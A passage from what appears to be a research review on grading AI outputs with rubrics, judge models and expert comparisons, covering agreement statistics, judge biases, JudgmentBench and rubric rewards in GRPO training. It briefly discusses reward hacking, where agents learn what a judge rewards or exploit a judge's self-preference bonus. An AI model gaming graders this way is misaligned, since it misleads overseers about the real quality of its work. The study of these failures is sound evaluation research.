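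The AppWorld results are evidence against the objection. DRACO's agent completed more tasks, according to tests it had never trained on, and averaged 14.7 turns instead of 18.7. An agent that had mainly learned to look careful would more likely have added steps. But AppWorld tasks have definite end states, and useless steps bring the agent no closer to them. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that better results do not prove that the credit went to the right steps.

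The risk is greater in research or consulting, where there is no test to run afterwards. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* suggests that judging whole attempts in hindsight may reduce reward hacking, because a fixed check gives the agent a fixed target. Its judge can also rerun the code, and the agent never sees the rubric. These safeguards help, but an agent can still learn what a judge rewards from scores alone, and the same five dimensions apply to every task. The judge scored Faraday above its rivals on the depth of its experiments, reproducing the claim and the look of the figure, but only level with Claude on integrity and faithful implementation.

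Naming a specific finding in a criterion can make it harder to meet without doing the work. An agent might meet "Checks the accounts against the bank statements" with a superficial check, but it can meet "Identifies the $60,000 deposit that appears in the accounts but not in the bank statements" only by making the comparison or by a very lucky guess. The second criterion takes more work to write because the expert has to know about the discrepancy in advance or plant it in the files. The agent can still find the discrepancy by any method.

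## Do graders who share a rubric agree?

Graders can disagree even about a criterion as specific as the one about the $60,000 deposit. If the agent writes only that "one deposit needs checking", a generous grader may mark the criterion as met, while a strict one would require the amount and the missing bank entry. If graders often disagree like this, a score depends partly on who graded the output.

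### Percentages, kappa and correlation

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree. Suppose two analysts each give 200 verdicts on a set of bakery memos:

| | Second analyst: met | Second analyst: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: met | 145 | 15 |
| First analyst: not met | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 verdicts, or 85%. But each analyst marked 80% of the criteria as met, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

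kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. If each analyst had marked half of the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure also doesn't show how little the analysts agree about failures. At least one of them marked 55 criteria "not met", but both did so for only 25 of those.

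*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes a software framework for grading with judge models, shows a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of their verdicts on AI research reports, but kappa was only 0.53.

Agreement can vary widely between criteria, which a single kappa doesn't show. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a human consensus with the majority vote of three judge models on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall, but ranged from 0.34 for a criterion about embellishment to 0.97 for one about missing referrals.

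Researchers often measure agreement on total scores with correlation, which ignores any constant difference between graders. If one analyst gives three memos 90, 75 and 60 and another gives them 80, 65 and 50, the correlation is 1. But with a pass mark of 70, the second memo passes with one analyst and fails with the other. And if each analyst grades a different model's memos, the model graded by the stricter analyst scores ten points lower for work of the same quality.

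### How closely do people agree?

Krumdick and colleagues found the closest agreement in FrontierFinance, the benchmark of financial spreadsheets, with a correlation of 0.986 among the graders and 0.965 between the graders and a lead expert. The graders rarely disagreed about numbers, but disagreed more about whether a colleague could check and maintain the spreadsheet. A finance analyst guided the graders and verified their scorecards, so these correlations don't show how closely the graders would agree on their own. The agents' scores also ranged from 35% to 81%, and correlations tend to be higher when outputs differ that much.

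Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, tested agreement on AI research reports more independently. A model used Wikipedia pages to write the criteria, each of which requires a report to state a particular fact, such as that the game Rogue inspired the later game Hack. Two people labelled each of 3,695 pairs of report and criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing each other's labels or the judge models' verdicts. Their kappa was 0.841, which is high, but checking whether a report states a fact takes less judgement than deciding whether its argument is sound.

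For sudo L7, Heiner and colleagues had a second software engineer grade five tasks that another engineer had already graded. The two agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts, and three model graders agreed with the first engineer on 85% to 86%. Both engineers could see the model graders' verdict before deciding whenever all three models agreed, which may have raised all of these figures. The study's published results don't cover GPT-6 Sol, the model that grades the leaderboard.

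Graders who agreed on most verdicts did not always agree on which of two attempts was better. GPT-6 Astra matched 86% of the first engineer's verdicts but preferred the same attempt as that engineer in only 9 of 15 pairs, whereas the second engineer agreed with the first on 14. Fifteen pairs are too few to tell how large the real difference is.

Three other studies cover different kinds of work. *BLUEX v2* (2026) grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, *DeepSurvey* (2026) grades literature surveys written by AI, and *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) grades how well people resolve conflicts and manage projects in conversation.

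| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | Correlation 0.965–0.986 | Correlation 0.627 |
| Huang and colleagues | Kappa 0.841 | Macro-F1 0.840–0.893 on two levels |
| *BLUEX v2* | 94.5%, kappa 0.82 | 87.0–89.5%, kappa 0.64–0.69 |
| *DeepSurvey* | Kappa 0.70 | Kappa 0.65 |
| Heiner and colleagues | 85% | 85–86% |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Kappa 0.45–0.64 | Similar |

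Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict. The measures differ, so an exact ranking is impossible, but agreement seems weaker where graders have to interpret more.

Sometimes most of the disagreement comes from one person. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three models scored 15 Thai bar-exam answers from 0 to 10. The average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large gaps more than small ones, was 0.47 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. But two of the examiners agreed with each other about as closely as the models did. The models' agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because models can make the same mistakes.

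### Strict graders, changing standards and cautious scores

Research on school and professional exams has long treated the grader as a source of error. The most familiar difference is severity, meaning how strict a grader is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the standard statistical tool for it, the many-facet Rasch model. For a criterion with two verdicts, the model amounts to

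log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the grader,

where p is the probability that the grader marks the criterion as met. If a memo's quality exceeds the criterion's difficulty by 1, a grader of severity 0 passes it 73% of the time, a grader of severity 1 passes it 50% of the time, and a grader of severity 2 only 27%. When graders score some of the same outputs, a program can estimate each one's severity and correct for it.

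That correction assumes a grader's severity stays constant, but it can drift during grading. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common models don't account for the order in which graders work, even though graders may anchor on earlier scores. For example, an analyst who has just given three memos a 5 may stay close to 5 for the next one. To detect drift, a team can slip previously graded outputs back into the queue.

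Some graders also avoid extreme scores. If an analyst gives every memo between 5 and 7 out of 10, good and bad memos get similar scores. Yes-or-no criteria prevent this because they have no middle score. Judge models may instead favor extreme scores. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash rate chatbot conversations on four graded scales, its ratings clustered toward the ends. The ratings matched the reference exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and were within one step in 85% to 93%.

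A judge model's standards can change when its developer releases a new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of more than 100,000 essay scores, tested whether such a shift could leave the model's agreement with people unchanged and so go unnoticed. In four of five comparisons between versions, agreement changed along with how strictly the model graded, so regular checks of agreement would probably have caught the shift. Anyone who changes the judge model partway through a comparison should still regrade the earlier outputs.

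### Training, shared examples and a third opinion

Assessment programs usually train graders by having them score the same sample outputs, compare verdicts and discuss the differences. This process, called calibration, doesn't remove all disagreement. The experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

Shared examples can also make judge models more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, with and without five graded answers in its instructions. The examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but introducing 32 new errors. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on graded answers did better, at 86.8%.

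In adjudication, a third person settles disagreements between graders. In Huang and colleagues' study, the third annotator reread the relevant passages and applied the same definitions. Adjudication gives every output a final verdict but doesn't make the first two graders more consistent, so the kappa of 0.841 rightly comes from the labels before adjudication. A team can also use the disputes to find bad criteria, since a criterion that graders repeatedly disagree about probably needs rewording.

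Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to the criteria in ResearchRubrics raised agreement between people and judge models by 1 to 3 points of macro-F1. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered macro-F1 from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They suggest that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

### Two verdicts or three?

Adding a third verdict, "partially satisfied", means graders also have to agree on where partial credit starts and ends, though it seems fairer to an output that does half of what a criterion requires. Sharma and colleagues compared grading with two and three verdicts, using nine expert annotators, three judge models and 303 reports by AI research agents. For the two-verdict version, they counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Agreement between the experts and the judge models, measured by macro-F1, was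 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

Some of that difference arises because merging two verdicts removes any disagreement between them. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5 with two levels but only 0.33 with three. Even so, the judges beat chance by a wider margin with two levels. Using two levels lowered all three agents' scores by 6 to 8 points but didn't change their ranking.

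Huang and colleagues also found closer agreement with two levels for all three of their judge models. With three levels, Qwen 3.8 Max was closer to the human labels than DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.718 against 0.630), but with two levels DeepSeek was closer (0.865 against 0.840). DeepSeek evidently had more trouble placing partial answers than telling complete ones from the rest.

Two scoring levels per criterion are therefore the better default for a judge model. If a partial answer deserves credit, the rubric's author can split the criterion in two.

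### Where judge models go wrong

Judge models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but they tend to be too lenient when they err. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge's main error was marking a criterion as met when people had not. The judge in FrontierFinance was also too generous. Constant leniency has little effect on a ranking, but it lets too many outputs past a fixed pass mark.

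Length may also influence grades. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then judge all the answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking of eight and 0.59 points on a 0-to-5 rubric. Longer answers can also be more complete, so not all of this is bias. The order of options can also affect judges' choices, so Rao and Callison-Burch's framework shuffles the options.

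A judge's agreement rate also depends on whether it is compared with any one expert or with the majority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies. But one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority only 51% of the time.

Comparing a judge with the experts' average can overstate how well it does relative to a single expert. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts used a scale of 1 to 5. The average correlation between two experts was 0.158, while the judge's correlation with the experts' average was 0.715. Averaging cancels out much of the experts' individual variation, so a fairer baseline is one expert's correlation with the average of the other 15, which would be roughly 0.34. The judge still agrees with the average more than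 a single expert does, but by less than the published figures suggest.

### Do judge models favor their own outputs?

Models that judge their own work tend to be kinder to it. Ansari and colleagues measured this with the same answers to doctors' questions:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names did not reduce this bias. On the 200 questions used for this test, it was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the judges were probably responding to style or content rather than to the names.

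The rubric scores were less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A judge that is strict toward every answer would produce this pattern, so strictness can hide self-preference. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study compares judges with each other, not with clinical quality.

Objective criteria do not prevent model judges from favoring their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or code passes a test. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It judged about 97% of the criteria correctly overall, so this ratio is based on relatively few mistakes.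 A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio, but among outputs of similar difficulty it was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. For two of the 12 judges, the ratio was slightly below 1, meaning no self-preference.

They also tested for self-preference on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, using the majority vote of five judge models as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 extra points out of 100 and the small model Gemma-4B gave itself almost 11, while the two Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. Criteria that deduct points and those about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to self-preference.

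A rubric helps more when it replaces comparison between outputs than when it only guides that comparison. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges gave verdicts on single criteria than when they compared two outputs directly. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked all eight answers with or without a rubric, and removing the rubric raised the average bias only from 1.22 to 1.26 places.

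A panel of judges from different developers also reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When a benchmark uses only one judge, its results may make the bias less of a concern. On sudo L7, for example, Claude models lead even though an OpenAI model does the grading, so favoritism toward OpenAI cannot explain which models rank highest.

Self-preference has a different effect in training, where the judge can be closely related to the policy, like the frozen copy that graded Goel and colleagues' research plans. GRPO cancels out a bonus that the judge gives equally to every output, but not one that varies with the criterion or the output's style. Over many rounds of training, the policy can learn to earn more of this varying bonus.

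## Does a rubric score match an expert's overall judgement?

Rubric scores can be reliable but not valid, because graders who agree on every verdict can still give the worse output the higher score. Suppose one memo on the bakery meets every criterion in the analyst's rubric. Another leaves out the recalculation but points out that, under a lease supplied with the task, the landlord can evict the bakery next year. The rubric has no criterion about the lease, so every grader scores the first memo higher, although most buyers would prefer the second.

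### What a list of criteria can miss

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that this problem is inherent in grading by criteria. He writes that even if nobody made mistakes, many student works would get one grade from a list of criteria and a different one from a judgement of the whole. University teachers recognized mismatches in both directions. Some work was brilliant overall without excelling on every criterion, and some did well on every criterion but was mediocre overall.

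One reason a rubric score can differ from an expert's overall judgement is that any list of criteria is only a sample. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 criteria. After fixing the list, teachers may also read an essay that makes them realize another quality matters. Other qualities may be impossible to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people learn through experience and cannot fully explain.

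Criteria can also interact. In the bakery memo, raising growth from 2% to 3% increases the value from $25.5 million to $29.4 million, and lowering the required return from 10% to 9% increases it to $29.1 million. A buyer might accept either change alone, but together they increase the value to $34.3 million. Scoring each assumption separately would not account for this combined effect.

Sadler proposes a strict test for a set of criteria, which is to try to find or create two kinds of work: excellent work that does not excel on every criterion, and work that is strong on every criterion but not excellent. If either exists, the criteria are insufficient. FrontierCode's hack reports are a practical version of this test. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it shows that mismatches happen but not how often.

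A rubric also directs the grader's attention. Chen and colleagues warn that a judge model given a list of things to look at may ignore everything else. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), for example, teachers' comments on AI-written classroom activities described clear differences in creativity and usefulness, but their ratings were inconclusive. A judge model gave every system nearly full marks on several criteria. Asking graders for comments as well as verdicts is an easy way to find differences that the scores miss.

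### When one impression colors every verdict

A grader who admires a memo's writing may also score its arithmetic generously. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. In an extreme case that Sadler cites, beginners marking school essays chose the total first and then divided it among the criteria, so the separate scores added no information to the overall impression.

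Halo is hard to measure because an essay that is good in one way is often good in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore used a statistical model to remove the effect of an essay's general quality, then checked whether a grader's remaining errors on different qualities were correlated. The average correlation was 0.26 for 12 judge models. For trained human graders, it ranged from almost zero on one set of essays to 0.26 on another. On average, the judge models therefore showed more halo than some human graders and about as much as others.

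Having the judge model consider one criterion at a time made little difference to accuracy in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. When three judge models judged the whole rubric at once instead, their accuracy on chemistry answers and medical replies changed by at most about two points.

### What a rubric score can explain

The main argument for rubrics is that people can see where a score came from. If the bakery memo gets 7 out of 10 because it lacks a recalculation, its author knows what to add. A developer can check whether a model often leaves out recalculations. A reviewer can also find mistakes in the rubric, as the analysts did with the Shake Shack, Intel and Tesla rubrics.

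Universities adopted stated criteria for similar reasons. *Mark My Words* quotes a British code of practice under which institutions should make assessment information clear and accessible, to reduce inconsistency and perceived unfairness. Sadler accepts these aims and lists the faults of overall grading, including drifting standards, marking an average essay too harshly after several excellent ones, and favoring a student the grader likes.

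A preference between two outputs gives none of this information. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, it also doesn't give an output a grade that is independent of the outputs it is compared with. The preferred output may still be unfit to send to a client.

### How comparative judgement works

Comparative judgement rests on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's argument, from 1927, that people are better at comparing two things than at giving each an absolute value. After one or more experts have made many such comparisons, a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each output. *Comparative judgement in education research* describes the usual choice, the Bradley–Terry model:

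probability that A beats B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are the scores of the two outputs. If they are equal, each output has a 50% chance of winning. If a is 1.1 higher than b, A wins about 75% of the time. The program finds the scores that best fit all the choices, so experts don't have to compare every possible pair.

Some supporters of comparative judgement say that its results are valid by definition, because experts made the choices. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* disputes this. Researchers writing for Loughborough University, who support the method, largely agree that this argument would be a weak basis for major reforms. Experts also don't always judge each piece of work as a whole. In a pilot described in *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements*, they mostly compared exam scripts question by question and relied on the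 mark scheme.

The advantage of comparative judgement may also come from having more judgements. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 school essays that examiners had already compared in pairs. Another 17 examiners had marked every essay the usual way. The researchers turned those marks into artificial comparisons, in which the essay with the higher mark won. The artificial comparisons predicted the students' other English results about as well as the real ones did, so placing two essays side by side had no special benefit in this study.

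Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, then tested a simplified mark scheme that several examiners could apply quickly. They checked each method's results against the students' marks on a similar essay:

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed mark scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.60–0.64 |
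| Simplified mark scheme | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |

Comparison needed almost twice as much time as the simplified scheme to reach the same correlation. Each method used different essays, and the differences between the simplified scheme and comparison were not statistically significant. Still, the results show that a fair test should give both methods similar numbers of judgements.

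### JudgmentBench: the same lawyers use both methods

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They used 30 tasks from a private benchmark built by the legal AI company Harvey, including revising a clause to favor a client and preparing questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

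Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 outputs for each task at each of three intended levels of quality. Its instructions set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and judgement, to the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate"). The researchers deliberately kept the differences subtle, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent version to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, which took about 242 hours.

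| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate of the output with the higher intended quality | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median minutes per judgement | 4.73 | 1.92 |

Eight judge models also had higher win rates with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.890 with comparisons but 0.465 with the rubric, slightly worse than guessing.

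### Why the two measures differ so much

The win rate is how often an individual judgement favours the output with the higher intended quality. When lawyers compared outputs, they chose that output about 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With rubrics, it got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Comparison therefore did better by about 13 percentage points for a single judgement.

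The rank correlation is calculated from all the lawyers' pooled judgements on a task, and pooling removes much of the individual error. The lawyers compared each pair of levels about 17 times per task. If each comparison were right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually put the two levels in the intended order in 91% of cases.

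Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Their average scores put two levels in the intended order in only 57% of cases. Yang and colleagues explain that more graders bring the average closer to the score the rubric tends to give each level. Adding graders therefore can't fix the order if those scores don't follow it.

The scale also exaggerates the contrast. With three levels and no ties, a task's rank correlation can be only 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and random orders average 0. A correlation of 0.908 therefore means the pooled order was usually perfect, even though individual lawyers disagreed with it a third of the time. The win rate is more relevant to someone who needs one expert to choose between two drafts, while the correlation is more relevant to a benchmark that pools many judgements.

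The individual criteria help explain why the rubrics did so poorly. About three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion were ties:

| Levels compared | Higher level earned more points | Equal | Higher level earned fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

The outputs often covered or missed the same required points. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria matched one of the six qualities in the instructions, usually completeness. A criterion for whether a memo mentions a deadline gives the same credit to a bare mention and a perceptive discussion. Total scores still varied widely, so the problem was not that every output earned nearly full marks.

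Deductions were also the reason GPT-5.4 often failed to score excellent outputs above intermediate ones. The average points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate outputs to 10.3 for excellent ones, but its deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0. Without deductions, it scored excellent outputs higher in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results.

### How much was length?

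The higher-quality output was the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. A program that only counted words would therefore have matched the intended order better than any lawyer or judge model did.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. In each comparison, a lawyer saw an excellent output they had judged before and a new good or intermediate one. If the excellent output had been 400 words longer than the output it was originally paired with, it was now about 400 words shorter than the new one. The excellent outputs' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

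The researchers then separated the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q:

- win rate before = 50% + Q + L
- win rate after = 50% + Q − L.

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, though the uncertainty range is roughly 44% to 94%. Under the model, the excellent output would have won 57% of the time if the two had been equally long.

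This result weakens the claim that comparison captured subtle legal quality, because much of its success depended on length, which a program can measure. It doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the new outputs may have gained useful content along with the extra words. The size of the original difference in length had no clear effect, with a win rate of 64.0% for the smallest differences and 65.7% for the largest.

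Other evidence on length is mixed. Benton and Gallacher found that comparing school essays favored long ones no more than marking them did, but their judges were experienced markers and the essays averaged only 500 words. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that judge models did not favor long answers when they used a rubric, whereas Ansari and colleagues found that longer medical answers scored higher even with a rubric.

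### Other reasons for caution

The intended order is also an imperfect measure of quality. It records what Opus 4.6 was told to produce, and telling a model to be excellent may change its style more than its legal reasoning. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic, but real documents often have mixed qualities, such as being deep but unclear, or precise but incomplete. When Yang and colleagues tested such mixtures with GPT-5.4 as the judge, comparison still beat the rubric by 13 points in win rate. That lead was about three points smaller than GPT-5.4's on original outputs one level apart, a difference that could be due to chance. No lawyers took part in the test of mixtures.

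Lawyers may also have good reasons to reject the intended order. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that experts can reasonably disagree about which legal answer is better. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers mostly saw different versions of the outputs. Pooling their choices gives a clear order but hides minority views that may be right.

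The figures on experience fit poorly with the idea that tacit knowledge explains the result. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice had a win rate of 74.3% with comparisons and 55.5% with rubrics. For those with at least 20 years, who should have the most tacit knowledge, the rates were 55.7% and 50.6%. However, the senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have preferred shorter documents. Comparison may have helped mainly because it is easier than scoring.

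Another possible cause is the rubrics themselves, which all came from one company's benchmark. Better rubrics might have done much better. The school essay results support this explanation. Artificial comparisons made from essay marks worked as well as real ones, but those made the same way from the lawyers' rubric scores gave a win rate of only 54.2%. The essay mark scheme described general qualities, such as precise vocabulary, whereas the legal rubrics listed specific points. The weak result may therefore come from narrow criteria rather than from scoring outputs one at a time. Yang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by also having the lawyers give each output a single overall mark.

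### Would the result carry over to code, science or finance?

Comparison has the same advantage elsewhere only if experts can see the important differences by reading the outputs. In finance, they often can't. The two valuations of the furniture maker, at $10.00 and $7.40 a share, could look equally professional, and an expert would have to open the annual report to find the wrong revenue figure. If a rubric states the correct revenue, the grader can spot the error immediately.

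The listed criteria would also have to leave out much of what makes the work good. Sadler excludes technical work from his argument when effectiveness, efficiency and robustness are all that matter. Code that only has to run correctly and quickly is an example, and tests can measure both correctness and speed. Comparison is more useful for judging whether code is easy to maintain, because a maintainer may prefer one patch before being able to say why.

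In science, a checklist suits the replication of a known experiment, while a specialist judging a research plan as a whole may notice that it is too complicated or misses the interesting question. GDPval already relies on experts' comparisons of finished work in many occupations.

Finally, the advantage would have to hold when length is no longer a clue to quality. In code, a longer patch may contain needless changes, and a longer financial report may bury its conclusion. Researchers in these fields should match outputs for length or reverse the length difference, as Yang and colleagues did. They could also use independent checks that are rarely available in law, such as whether a patch needs repairs a month later.

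### Using both methods

A practical approach is to use a rubric for requirements that experts can state and comparison for the rest. For the bakery, a grader would first reject memos with a wrong value or invented facts. An analyst would then compare the remaining memos and choose the one they would send to the buyer. This would rule out a well-written memo with poor arithmetic but still let the analyst choose the one that mentioned the lease, if it passed the first stage. It would also save expert time, because analysts wouldn't have to compare memos that had already failed.

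Experts can also use a rubric's criteria to guide a comparison between outputs instead of adding up points, as Yang and colleagues suggest. According to *SoK*, a judge model that compared answers this way matched ordinary rubric grading on US law exams. Asking for a reason on each criterion would provide some of the diagnostic detail that a bare preference lacks, but *SoK* notes that nobody has tested comparisons that use both reasons and fixed reference answers.

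Graders could also compare outputs on one quality at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings on five dimensions. They agreed more when they compared two paintings than when they scored each one. Agreement rose most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for color. Following this pattern, a rubric could use yes-or-no verdicts for facts and comparisons for qualities such as persuasiveness.

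Comparisons can also improve the rubric. When experts prefer the lower-scoring output, the rubric's author can ask them why. If the reason is the lease, the author adds a criterion for it. If the experts can't explain their choice, the author can keep the comparison as part of the assessment instead of inventing a criterion that only seems to explain it. Some training methods also draw new criteria from pairs of outputs while the model learns.

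## What does a model learn when a rubric is its reward?

Several of the studies above use GRPO, a training method in which the model learns only from differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt. What the model learns from a rubric therefore depends on which outputs the rubric scores differently and which it scores higher.

### One training step

Suppose the policy writes four memos for the bakery prompt. The judge model scores them on the original rubric, with weights of 4 for the value, 3 for the recalculation, 1 for the owner's departure and 2 for inventing no facts. The reward is the share of the 10 points earned. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

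advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Here the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22.

| Memo | What it misses | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The owner's departure | 0.9 | +1.34 |
| B | The recalculation | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| C | The correct value and the owner's departure | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| D | The correct value and the recalculation | 0.3 | −1.34 |

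Training then makes the text of memos A and B more probable and the text of C and D less probable, with larger advantages producing larger changes. The step stays small because moving a token's probability more than about 20% in the intended direction brings no extra benefit, and because the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model.

Memo B gets a positive advantage only because the other three memos scored worse. If they had scored 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, training would have made memo B less probable. All four memos meet the criterion about invented facts, so deleting it would leave every advantage unchanged.

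*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that one wrong verdict can reverse what the model learns. If the judge mistakenly accepts memo C's value, C's reward rises to 0.9 and its advantage goes from −0.45 to +0.82. The advantage of memo B, which has the right value, drops from +0.45 to 0. Training would then reinforce the wrong valuation and ignore one of the right ones.

### When every output earns the same reward

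A group whose outputs all earn the same reward teaches nothing, as noted earlier, and this happens often when the reward is simply pass or fail. If each output passes independently with probability p, the chance that all G outputs in a group get the same result is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the example of a hard prompt with a 10% success rate and eight outputs. Under the formula, the probability that all eight succeed or all eight fail is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%, almost all of it from groups in which every output fails.

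| Success rate | Identical rewards with 8 outputs | Identical rewards with 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Generating more outputs helps, but each one takes computing time. Grading with a rubric can instead reveal differences among outputs that all fail or all pass. For example, two memos with the wrong value may still differ in whether they discuss the owner's departure.

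### More signal, and better signal

Bansal and colleagues at Vanguard, an investment company, tested this idea on search. Their policy rewrites a user's question as a search query, and a fixed search system then retrieves passages. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's intent (35% of the weight), keeping names, dates and other key details (25%), being specific (25%) and being a clean, single-line query (15%). A judge model scores each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

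The full reward combines this rubric score with retrieval measures, mainly how high the passages containing the answer rank in the results. Before training, the researchers sampled eight rewrites per question and counted the groups in which the rewards differed at all. They then trained a small Qwen model with each reward:

| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in the top three passages |
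|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | n/a | 71.9% |
| Answer found or not | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval score in a few coarse bands | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Detailed retrieval measures | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Detailed retrieval measures and the rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

The rubric accounts for little of the rise from 6.5% to 44%, because the retrieval measures alone reached 41.4%. But those measures just brought the model back to the level of the original questions, and only adding the rubric clearly improved on that. A reward therefore has to score outputs differently and favor the better ones. Two judge models not used in training also gave slightly higher ratings to answers based on the rubric-trained model's searches.

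Most groups with identical rewards were probably easy. With the pass-or-fail reward, every rewrite failed in only about 18% of groups, so every rewrite must have succeeded in roughly 75%. The finer reward helped mainly by distinguishing good rewrites from each other, although the 43% example concerns hard prompts.

The model trained on Natural Questions, a set of general rather than financial questions. The retrieval measures also work only when there is a known answer to look for in the passages, and many requests for financial advice have none. The study is therefore good evidence that a hundred expert judgements can improve a reward, but not that the method works in finance.

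### Partial credit or all the criteria?

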